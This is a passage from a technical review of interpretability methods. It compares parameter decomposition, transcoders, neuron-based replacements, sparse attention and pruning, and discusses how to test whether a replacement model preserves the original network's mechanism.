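Vigouroux and Sharkey then moved to a model with 12 blocks, about the size of GPT-2 small. It completes two very common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents and adjusted their sizes, which made the model give each completion to the other line. Predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where the model expected "np" or "pd" for other reasons. This is stronger evidence than another ablation would be, because training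 hadn't optimised for such a swap and they tried it on only these two pairs. They caution that short memorised phrases are easy targets. If a model has redundant mechanisms for a task, the decomposition may find only some of them and leave the others in the remainder.

An outside test on larger models went badly for VPD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix from each of three models and compared VPD with a method of their own. In the intruder test, where guessing gives 0.20, and in an editing test, they found:

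| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, intruder score | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Their method, intruder score | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD, edit precision relative to random | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Their method, edit precision relative to random | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

For the last two rows, they removed the parts that seemed to affect a chosen feature most and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. A value of 1 means removing random parts would have done as well. Ignoring low importances, which had helped VPD on the small model, didn't lift its intruder scores much above chance on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues think the problem is that VPD learns from the model's final output, which is a weak signal for one matrix in a deep network. Poor tuning could also contribute, since VPD is sensitive to several settings.

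Their method learns from the output of the matrix itself, and each part switches on together with a feature of a sparse autoencoder. It doesn't require the parts to sum to the original weights, or unimportant parts to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues point out that without these requirements, a transcoder also counts as a parameter decomposition, with its features as the parts.

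The high scores therefore don't show that the new method is more faithful. The special part $P_x$ in the earlier example reproduces the matrix's output on $x$ exactly and is active on a single, perfectly coherent kind of input, so it would score well on both the training loss and the intruder test. Cao and colleagues found that adding VPD's faithfulness terms often lowered the readability and editing scores. On large models, nobody has yet produced a decomposition that is both readable and robust to the ablations VPD was designed to withstand.

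## The view that training should start at the original weights and change little

A mask or a parameter decomposition leaves the original weights unchanged. A looser form of anchoring starts from the original model or its neurons and lets training change the weights or add to them, but limits the size of the change. The hope is that training will simplify the existing mechanism, since that should take less change than building a new one.

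An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows why the starting point matters. They froze one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a student layer to reproduce its outputs. The student had the same design and the same number of neurons (10,240) but started from random weights. After training, it explained 97.7% of the variance, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart in it with similar read and write directions (a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both). A student with an eighth as many neurons explained about 85% of the variance but had counterparts for fewer than 1% of the original neurons. The full-size student could have reached zero error by copying the original layer exactly, but training didn't find that solution. A student that starts at the original weights is an exact copy before training begins.

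Starting from a trained model also has a practical advantage, since that model can be much larger than the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues train from scratch. They find it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their models interpretable.

### Distance penalties and masked updates

A distance penalty adds the size of the change to the training loss:

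$$L=D_\text{KL}\big(f(x;W)\,\Vert\,f(x;W')\big)+\lambda\,S(W')+\mu\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $S(W')$ stands for whatever should become simpler, such as the number of nonzero weights, and $\mu$ sets how tightly the penalty holds the new weights $W'$ to the old ones. A masked update instead allows any change at some positions and none at the others:

$$W'=W+m\odot\Delta W.$$

In practice, training multiplies each gradient by the mask before updating the weights.

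Neither formula measures a change in mechanism. As the first section noted, a ReLU neuron's input and output weights can be rescaled without changing its function. If the neuron computes $a\,\text{ReLU}(wx)$ with $w=a=1$, multiplying $w$ by 10 and dividing $a$ by 10 leaves every output the same but moves the weights by a squared distance of $9^2+0.9^2\approx 82$. In contrast, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, whose inputs are 0 or 1, is active only when both inputs are 1. Changing the constant from −1 to 0 makes it count how many inputs are 1, but moves the parameters by a squared distance of only 1. A mask that allows a change at a single position would also permit this.

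Training that starts at the original weights rarely makes the harmless change, because moving the weights in that direction leaves the output the same, so training to match the output gives no gradient along it. A small change that matters is the greater danger.

One repair is to compare quantities that rescaling leaves alone, such as the product of a neuron's input and output weights, which is 1 in both versions of the first neuron. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer has this property as well. Another is to weight the distance by the inputs that a layer actually receives, as Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*:

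$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(W-W')\rVert^2=\text{tr}\big((W-W')^\top G\,(W-W')\big),\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[h^\top h].$$

The row vector $h$ is the layer's input. An error in a direction that activations rarely take adds little to the weighted distance, while the unweighted distance counts errors in all directions equally. The weighted distance therefore does little to prevent training from changing how the layer responds to unfamiliar inputs.

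### The nearest tests of a masked update

Nobody seems to have tested a masked update as a way to build a replacement model. Lin and colleagues' reversible fine-tuning, whose formula appears in the first section, adds a new behaviour instead of explaining existing ones. Two other methods come close.

Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. For a single matrix, they fit $A$ and $B$ to the original's activations with the weighted distance above, and they match the fidelity of transcoders while using less than 1% as much data. When they replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the small errors add up, so they fine-tune the nonzero entries of $A$ and $B$ on ordinary text prediction and keep the zeros fixed.

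This last step is a masked update, although it starts from an approximation of the original. The fine-tuning loss compares the replacement's predictions with the text, so only the starting point and the pattern of zeros tie the replacement to the original. Yan and colleagues find circuits with fewer connections than other methods do, but they score each circuit against the replacement it came from. A small circuit in the replacement is good evidence about the original only if fine-tuning did not change the mechanism.

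Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, apply a masked update to a model's original weights to improve its mathematics. They first find the token at which a wrong solution departs from a right one. In one example, a solution reaches the words "6 girls were absent, but", and the model goes wrong if the next token is "no" instead of "the". They then learn a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons, in which a value of 1 doubles a component's output. They train the mask to select a small set of components whose doubling favours the right token. Finally, they take up to 50 gradient steps that change only the weights of those components.

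Changing as little as 1.59% of the components raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by up to 11.4%. Prakash and colleagues expected this to strengthen existing circuits, since earlier studies had found that fine-tuning often does so, and choosing components by doubling their present output makes that more likely. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed, but they measure what the model can do, so they can't show that the selected components still work as before.

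### Keeping only the strongest neurons

The most thorough evidence on staying close to the original comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who built a replacement from the original's own neurons. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, as noted earlier, each neuron reads two directions, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is $a=\sigma(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)$. When the gate is wide open, $\sigma(g\cdot x)$ is close to $g\cdot x$, and the activation responds to small changes in the input along

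$$\nabla a\approx(u\cdot x)\,g+(g\cdot x)\,u.$$

This points along $u+g$ if the two dot products are about equal, and along $u-g$ if they have opposite signs. Each neuron therefore behaves like two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, each with its own read direction.

At every token, they keep the $k$ strongest activations in a layer, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B this does badly on its own, with a high KL divergence and a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always giving the average output. They then train one linear correction per layer,

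$$\hat y=W_\text{recon}\,y_k+b,$$

where $y_k$ is the output of the neurons that remain. $W_\text{recon}$ starts as the identity matrix, so training begins with the neurons exactly as they were. The correction leaves every neuron's read directions and activations alone and passes all the write directions through the same map. For Gemma 3 4B it has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

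As the first section reported, the corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but left much more variance unexplained in every model tested. Adding a linear path from the layer's input to its output brought the unexplained variance below the transcoders' too, but that path has no neurons to interpret. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the corrections were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, and standard transcoders are not. Karvonen's experiments with autoencoders showed that a short period of such training helps a good deal on its own. Even so, a small adjustment to the original neurons was enough to recover most of the model's behaviour.

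An edit to these units also applies directly to the original weights. Gemma 3 27B tends to sound distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced this to 41 neurons and multiplied those neurons' output weights by −4. The share of conversations with a high frustration score fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks didn't change.

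### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Transcoders start from random weights, but many of their features end up close to a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Two thirds of the way through that model, neuron features make up 8.9% of the features in one open transcoder but 63.8% of its activity. In Gemma 3 27B the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features make up a larger share of features in larger models because those models have more neurons to copy, while the transcoders have the same width.

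These are the features that earlier accounted for most of the agreement between the Jacobians. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they alone reach an alignment of about 0.3, the same as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together reach about 0.05. This test somewhat favours neurons, since the original layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. But a feature that combined several neurons as the layer does should also improve the match, and few seem to.

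Another check is to train again from different random weights, since a feature that describes the original network should reappear. The table gives fuller counts for the pairs of TopK transcoders mentioned earlier, which differ only in random seed and keep 64 features active at every token.

| Width of transcoder | Features that recur | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
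| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of neuron features recur, and they make up the majority of recurring features in most of these transcoders. The number of recurring features levels off near 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer (one feature for each sign of each neuron). Adding hundreds of thousands more features yields few new recurring ones.

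However, this depends on how the transcoder decides which features are active. In a JumpReLU transcoder, each feature switches on above a learned threshold. One with 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these are. Many widely used transcoders have this design, so it would be a mistake to dismiss everything except the copies as noise.

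They also measured what share of each feature's squared decoder length goes to later layers in two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The less a feature resembled a neuron, the larger this share was, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer. For features unlike any neuron, the share was typically above 80%. This fits the account of Lange and colleagues, in which cross-layer features skip steps. It would also occur if some features correctly summarised a signal that several layers strengthen in turn, because no single neuron does that.

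The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which came up earlier, allow a check against a known mechanism. Zeroing them lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in an open transcoder that write to the same small set of directions. Of these, 63 closely match the neurons' write directions and 24 match them only moderately. They then removed the features' contributions from the original layer's output:

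| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 moderate matches | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the close matches implement the mechanism and that the moderate ones are artifacts of incomplete training. However, the last row shows that removing both groups does far more damage than removing either alone, so the moderate matches may supply part of the answer when the close ones are missing.

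### Starting a transcoder at the neurons

Neuron initialization starts training from the original network's neurons, in case training from a random start doesn't find them all. Each encoder direction begins as a randomly chosen $u+g$ or $u-g$ with 10% noise, and each decoder begins at zero. The rest of the training is unchanged. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder has a similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. For decoders, it rose from 12% to 93%. Training also converged faster and left fewer features permanently inactive.

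The encoder figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because features in TopK transcoders that don't copy neurons also hardly move during training. Their median similarity to their random starting direction was 0.48, so many encoders would stay near a neuron just because they began there. The decoders are better evidence, since they started at zero and training had to find their directions. However, about 69% of the features in one neuron-initialized transcoder didn't count as copies when the similarity threshold was 0.6 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

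Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried two stronger interventions. One gives each neuron 16 features of its own, which can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest in the layer. The other keeps neuron initialization and adds a term to the loss that pulls each feature towards a combination of its four nearest neurons:

$$L_\text{align}=-\lambda\sum_j\big(c_j^\text{enc}+c_j^\text{dec}\big),$$

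where $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between feature $j$'s direction and a weighted sum of the corresponding neuron directions. These are the results with 32 active features:

| Training | Variance unexplained | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron initialization | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Features tied to one neuron | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
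| Pulled towards four neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |

All three interventions bring the features' weights much closer to the original's neurons and only slightly worsen reconstruction, but they barely improve the Jacobian's alignment. Doubling the number of active features in the standard transcoder helped more, raising the alignment to 0.276. This is the most direct evidence so far that closeness in weights is a poor proxy for closeness in mechanism.

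The interventions didn't clarify what the features mean either. In one test, a language model had to match texts that activate a feature to the neurons nearest to that feature. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 73% of the time with the standard transcoder and between 60% and 66% with the three interventions.

### What single neurons miss

A replacement made of neurons keeps whatever mixture of meanings each neuron has. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three active neurons in layer 22, none of which stands for red alone. One also fires on "transparent", another fires on colours in general, and the last fires on words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A transcoder had features that fired only on "red". The write direction of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons,

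$$0.68\,n_{5039}+0.38\,n_{7405}+0.15\,n_{10100}+0.09\,n_{4137},$$

with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the strongest of the four alone. Here the transcoder seems to have recombined the original's units into something clearer without inventing anything.

Two-word phrases are harder to judge. As the first section noted, a Gemma transcoder had a dedicated feature for most of them, while almost none had a dedicated neuron. The neurons still carry the information, because a simple classifier reading a few of them can detect the phrases very accurately. Whether a transcoder has a dedicated feature for a phrase also depends heavily on its training. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder had one for 2.6% of the phrases, and a version with a different training objective had one for 21.7%, although classifiers did about equally well with both. The original network may not use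 a feature that appears or disappears depending on how the transcoder was trained.

### Making a trained model's attention sparse

Transcoders and thresholded neurons leave attention as it was. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a trained language model and remove most of the connections between tokens. They add a random gate to each connection, which is open with a probability that depends on the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$:

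$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big),\qquad \text{output}=\Big[A\odot\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\Big]V.$$

A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas ordinary attention always lets a little through. The layer is otherwise the same as the original, so it can use the original weights unchanged.

Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the cross-entropy loss (CE) stays at or below a target $\tau$:

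$$\min_\theta\sum_\ell\mathbb{E}\,\lvert A_\ell\rvert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CE}\le\tau.$$

To enforce the condition, the method turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\Big[\sum_\ell\mathbb{E}\,\lvert A_\ell\rvert+\lambda(\text{CE}-\tau)\Big].$$

$\lambda$ grows when the loss is above the target, which gives accuracy more weight, and shrinks when the loss is below it, so training closes more gates. Draye and colleagues also penalise the KL divergence from the original network's predictions, which makes training more stable.

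| Model | Original loss | Final loss | Attention connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion weights) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The final losses are slightly higher than the original ones, by about 0.02 and 0.05, because the researchers chose targets that allowed the increase. In the sparse models, the circuits that account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer had between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer attention heads and between 5 and 97 times fewer connections. On a letter-copying task, GPT-2's circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9, and those 9 showed a clean, well-known copying pattern.

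Draye and colleagues don't show that the old mechanism survived. They constrain the loss but not the weights or internal states, and they train for a long time (1.2 million steps for GPT-2). They describe the model as reorganising its connectivity, and one of their results suggests a new mechanism. When they ranked heads by average importance across many prompts on a task about comparing years, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original. They suspect that it uses different circuits for different versions of the task.

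Some evidence suggests that the sparse model preserves the original mechanism. When it completes "The opposite of 'large' is", its main features and the way attention connects them match earlier findings on how another model handles this prompt. But this is only one prompt, and two models can work in broadly the same way while differing in the details. Because every head keeps its place in the network, researchers could switch off the same 9 copying heads in the original GPT-2 and see whether copying fails there too.

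### Adding a sparse part to a frozen model

Transcoder adapters limit the change in another way. As an earlier section described, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* adds them beside a base model's frozen MLP layers to capture what reasoning training changed. Each block computes

$$\hat h'_\ell=\hat h_{\ell-1}+\text{Attn}^\ell_\text{target}(\hat h_{\ell-1}),\qquad \hat h_\ell=\hat h'_\ell+\text{MLP}^\ell_\text{base}(\hat h'_\ell)+T^\ell(\hat h'_\ell),$$

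where the attention comes from the reasoning model, the MLP layer comes from the base model, and $T^\ell$ is the only part that training changes.

Modelling a difference is much easier than modelling a whole layer. The replacement used 10 active features per layer, whereas ordinary transcoders need 20 to 200. It chose a different top token from the reasoning model 9.2% of the time, and fine-tuning all the base model's MLP weights on the same data only reduced this to 8.5%.

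As noted earlier, later layers don't seem to compensate for earlier ones. This finding comes from inserting only the replacement's first $k$ layers, its last $k$ layers, or a single layer into the reasoning model. KL divergence fell steadily as fewer layers came from the replacement.

The result for single layers is the most informative because inserting one layer in the middle requires switching between the models twice, which training never did. Inserting the first $k$ or the last $k$ layers requires only one switch, and training had already included passes like that. The test still compares whole layers by their effect on predictions, so it can't detect when a layer produces the right output by a different mechanism.

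Subtracting the hesitation features described earlier from the reasoning model at full strength made its output incoherent, so the researchers had to use half strength. The features clearly affect the same behaviour in both models, but they do not exactly describe what reasoning training added.

The method also can't distinguish new computation from a change in how existing computation is represented. If reasoning training only rotated or rescaled the directions in which an MLP layer writes, the adapter would need features to represent the difference, even though the layer might be computing the same thing. About 48% of the features in one adapter looked like those of any language model, and only about 9% seemed directly related to reasoning. Some of the rest may reflect such superficial changes. The frozen MLP layers, which do most of the computation, remain as hard to interpret as before.

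### Pruning a vision transformer

The simplest way to change little is to delete weights from a trained model and fine-tune the rest. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether this makes a vision transformer easier to understand. A vision transformer classifies images by treating small patches as tokens. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and trained the remaining ones to recover accuracy. As a control, Zhang gave the unpruned model the same fine-tuning.

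Zhang then learned a mask for each of 100 image classes to find the smallest set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decisions about that class. The procedure limits the rescaling by layer normalisation that made some circuits in the replication study look too small. It also compares circuits only when they match their models equally well.

| | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
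| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Accuracy kept with a random 10% of nodes switched off | 76% | 50% | 2% |

The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly the weights split into separate groups than the same weights would in random positions. Pruning doubled or quadrupled this gap, but the circuits became slightly larger. They contained several times fewer weights, although only because the whole model had fewer. Someone who judged the pruned models by their weights would conclude that the models had become simpler, even though their computation had not.

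The original model's circuits do seem to capture something real. In a model with 70% of its weights pruned and no fine-tuning, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to performance on that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Accuracy on the American alligator class, for instance, fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored its circuit.

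Starting at the original weights does little to guarantee that a model will keep behaving like the original. In the control, fine-tuning the unpruned model on labels moved its predictions away from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.75, about as far as pruning 70% of the weights and fine-tuning on labels (0.72). Training the pruned model on the original's predictions instead reduced the divergence to 0.15. The training target therefore did more than the starting weights to keep the pruned model's behaviour close to the original's.

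Zhang suggests that training a network with sparse weights from the start can organise its computation around sparsity, while pruning cuts connections from a computation that dense training has already organised. This would explain why the sparse models of Gao and colleagues have small circuits and pruned ones don't. It also points to a conflict in this approach, because a replacement that preserves the original's mechanism may stay just as complicated, and the sparse attention models may have become much simpler only by changing how they work. These studies differ in the kind of model and in what they made sparse, so a fair test would apply both treatments to one network whose mechanism is already known.

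## What counts as the same mechanism and how to test for it

A replacement model can match the original network well on one measure and badly on another. Which measure matters depends on what "the same mechanism" means, and people who build and criticise replacement models use the phrase differently.

### Three definitions applied to multiplication

Georg Lange gives the example of two models that multiply perfectly by different methods. Suppose the original computes 12 × 13 by adding 12 thirteen times. The replacement uses the method taught in school, adding 12 × 3 = 36 and 12 × 10 = 120. Both get 156, and they give the same answer as each other for every other pair of numbers.

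The reader who objected to Lange has the weakest definition and cares about faithfulness only so far as it predicts the original's behaviour on new inputs. By that definition, the school method is perfectly faithful because it never makes a wrong prediction.

Lange also requires the same intermediate steps. The original passes through 12, 24, 36 and so on, and never adds 36 to 120, so the school method does not meet this requirement. It is less clear which steps should count, because most people would say that two networks both add repeatedly even if one held its running total in binary and the other in decimal.

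Under Lucius Bushnaq's test, as another researcher summarises it, any change to the replacement, such as switching off one part, must correspond to some change in the original's weights. Suppose someone deletes the entry for 2 × 3 from the replacement's times table, so that it counts as zero. Then 12 × 13 comes to 150 instead of 156, while 12 × 12 is still 144. The original has only an adder and a counter, and no simple change to either would spoil exactly the products that use 2 × 3, so the school method fails this test too.

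This definition refers to weights because a researcher can always produce a matching change to the activations by computing the altered replacement's output and pasting it into the original. Even for weights, "correspond" needs some limit, since a network with enough spare capacity could store a times table with one entry missing. The definition is less strict than parameter decomposition. If a network has mechanisms A, B and C, weights must exist for the network without A, without A and B, and so on, but removing A doesn't have to subtract the same matrix each time.

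The definitions largely agree when someone plans to edit the model. An engineer who wants to remove one skill has to predict how the edited model will behave, and a mistake about the intermediate steps makes that prediction wrong. For someone who only runs the model unchanged, two methods that always give the same output are interchangeable.

### Why outputs can't identify a mechanism

The central argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that a behavioural criterion supports conclusions only about differences that show up in behaviour. If two mechanisms give the same output in every test, they are equally faithful by that criterion, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

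The paper develops this argument for a tool that describes a model's internal states in English. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the rebuilt activations recover about 60 to 80% of the variance for three Claude models. A description might contain two claims, that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

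Some evidence suggests that the score works this way. The tool's developers deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much the error rose. Deleting true claims raised it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related topic raised it more than deleting unrelated ones, as expected if the score rewards closeness and not truth. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. All the deleted claims were about the input text, though, so the experiment didn't directly test claims about what the model was doing.

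The argument applies to transcoders with some qualification. A low error shows that the active features carry enough information to produce the layer's output, but it doesn't support a label that assigns a purpose to a feature. However, a transcoder is more constrained than a description is, because it has to compute that output from the layer's input.

Intervening on the original network gives better evidence because the replacement wasn't trained to pass that test. The paper accepts the experiment that swapped a "Texas" feature for a "California" one as the best standard available, but argues that it only reduces the problem, since the features still belong to the transcoder. This is correct, but it is true of any finite set of experiments. Each new kind of intervention rules out some rival mechanisms, and researchers can keep adding kinds. A more practical worry is that independent checks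 are hardest to find for the most important claims, such as whether a model believes it is being tested.

### Proven limits on the mismatch

The title of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests a proof that faithful replacements are impossible. The formal results in it are of another kind. Ladner and Althoff prove upper limits on how far a replacement layer's output can differ from the original's:

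$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal H.$$

The norm is the largest error in any single coordinate. The set $\mathcal H$ encloses the states that a sentence and its variants, such as versions with synonyms substituted, produce at that layer. A verification program computes an upper bound on the difference over the whole set, including untested points. An attack that searches for inputs where the difference is large gives a lower bound, so the true worst case lies between the two.

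Small changes in wording can change which features are active. In one example, a small rewording changes a sentence's main features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. The table gives the overlap between the 20 strongest transcoder features before and after an attack, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

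| Transcoder for | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.31 means that nine or ten do. Some of this instability comes from the original network. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word changes, and a faithful replacement should change when the original does.

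In GPT-2, the worst-case mismatch was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. The largest mismatch found by attacks rose along with the proven upper bound, so loose proofs don't explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff then retrained an autoencoder for one layer, adding the verifier's bound to the loss. This cut the proven bound by about 90% and left 81% fewer features active, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived every rewording.

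A small $\delta$ would rule out Olah's datapoint feature, which gives wrong outputs right beside the memorised point. It can't distinguish the two methods of multiplication, for which $\delta$ is zero. The proofs also cover one layer at a time. Combining them into a guarantee for the whole network would require larger sets, about five times as large at the GPT-2 layer with the retrained autoencoder.

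### The reply from causal abstraction

The sceptical argument is strongest when outputs are the only evidence. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose a criterion that uses interventions throughout. They treat the network and its explanation as two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from the others. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into values in the simpler model, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions. The explanation is faithful if

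$$\tau(\text{network after intervention } i)=\text{simple model after intervention }\omega(i).$$

An explanation may leave out detail and still meet this condition, so whether two networks have the same mechanism depends on the level of description. At the coarsest level, the simple model has only an input and an output, and the condition reduces to comparing behaviour, which is the weakest of the three definitions. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and set every value in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. In practice, they score an explanation by how often swapping values between inputs has the predicted effect.

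The multiplication example shows how such a test works. The school method has a variable for the tens part, which is 120 for 12 × 13 and 240 for 12 × 24. If we start from 12 × 13 and swap in the tens part from 12 × 24, the school method predicts 36 + 240 = 276. In the network that adds repeatedly, we might look for the tens part in the running total after ten additions. That total is 120 in both cases, so the network still outputs 156 after the swap, and the school method fails as an explanation of this network.

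But we could have looked after ten additions in the first case and after twenty in the second. The swap then replaces 120 with 240, the network makes its three remaining additions, and the answer is 276. By this test, repeated addition implements the school method, provided the translation can use the tens digit to decide where to look.

### Translations that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the criterion empty if nothing limits the translation. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must give different states at every layer, and every layer must have states that lead to each possible output. The network must have enough room to match the algorithm's order of steps.

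This is roughly because each state still identifies its input. A powerful enough translation can read off the input, run the algorithm itself, apply the swap and choose a state that makes the later layers give the required answer, almost regardless of what the network itself computes.

Experiments suggest that such translations can also be learned. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names, on the standard task about Mary and John, using language models with 31 to 410 million weights. A nonlinear translation gave the predicted answer on essentially every held-out swap, even in models with random weights. It also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. In the one case where the study followed training, linear translations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

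Restricting the translation to linear maps keeps the test meaningful, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. If some of them don't, the test will reject true explanations. Nobody has a principled way to choose how flexible the translation should be. The same caution applies to the bridges that Gao and colleagues train between dense and sparse models, although these are close to linear.

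Less freedom doesn't always give a unique answer either. In networks small enough to check every candidate, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network, and that a single algorithm could match several parts of that network.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare interpretations without choosing an algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the task. They then check whether a network's internal states are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map converts one set of states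 into the other.

If both networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time. With $n$ rounds, one check from each side per round, and $s$ checks in which the variant was closer, the score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

It is 1 when the checks split evenly and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 small transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Each transformer used one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. On the Mary-and-John task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that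 found different circuits in the two families, though a few pairs from different families scored higher for unknown reasons.

They also prove a bound on the distance between two interpretations:

$$d_\text{interp}\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_\text{repr}+\text{error terms}.$$

Here $d_\text{repr}$ is the difference between the networks' states, and each $\kappa$ measures how much the implementations of an interpretation can vary. A vague interpretation fits very different networks, so its $\kappa$ is large and the bound is uninformative.

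The method seems better suited to independently trained networks than to transcoders. A transcoder trained to match every layer's output has almost the same internal states as the original by design, so a high score would reveal little about how each layer computes them. The method also requires knowing beforehand which components the task doesn't need.

### What each test can detect

No single test covers every way in which a replacement can go wrong.

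| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output KL divergence | Different predictions on the texts tested | Any other mechanism that gives the same predictions |
| Derivative agreement | Wrong responses to small changes, as with a memorised input | Differences further away, or in steps between matched points |
| Random ablation | Parts that usually interfere with each other | Rare combinations that do great damage |
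| Adversarial ablation | The most damaging combinations | Whether a failure is a real fault or accumulated noise |
| Prompts unlike the training data | A wrong rule that happened to fit the training prompts | Mechanisms that agree on all inputs |
| Agreement across seeds | Features that depend on the random start | Mistakes that the loss rewards every time |
| Recovery of a known answer | Errors in the mechanism itself | Failures that occur only in ordinary networks |

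Derivative agreement is closer to a behavioural test than it appears. Two functions that agree everywhere also have the same derivatives, so comparing the Jacobians of two whole multiplication networks wouldn't distinguish their methods. The comparison is useful when applied to each layer separately. Testing on new prompts is also purely behavioural, but it takes little effort and can be decisive, as it was for the pruned circuits that predicted the wrong pronoun.

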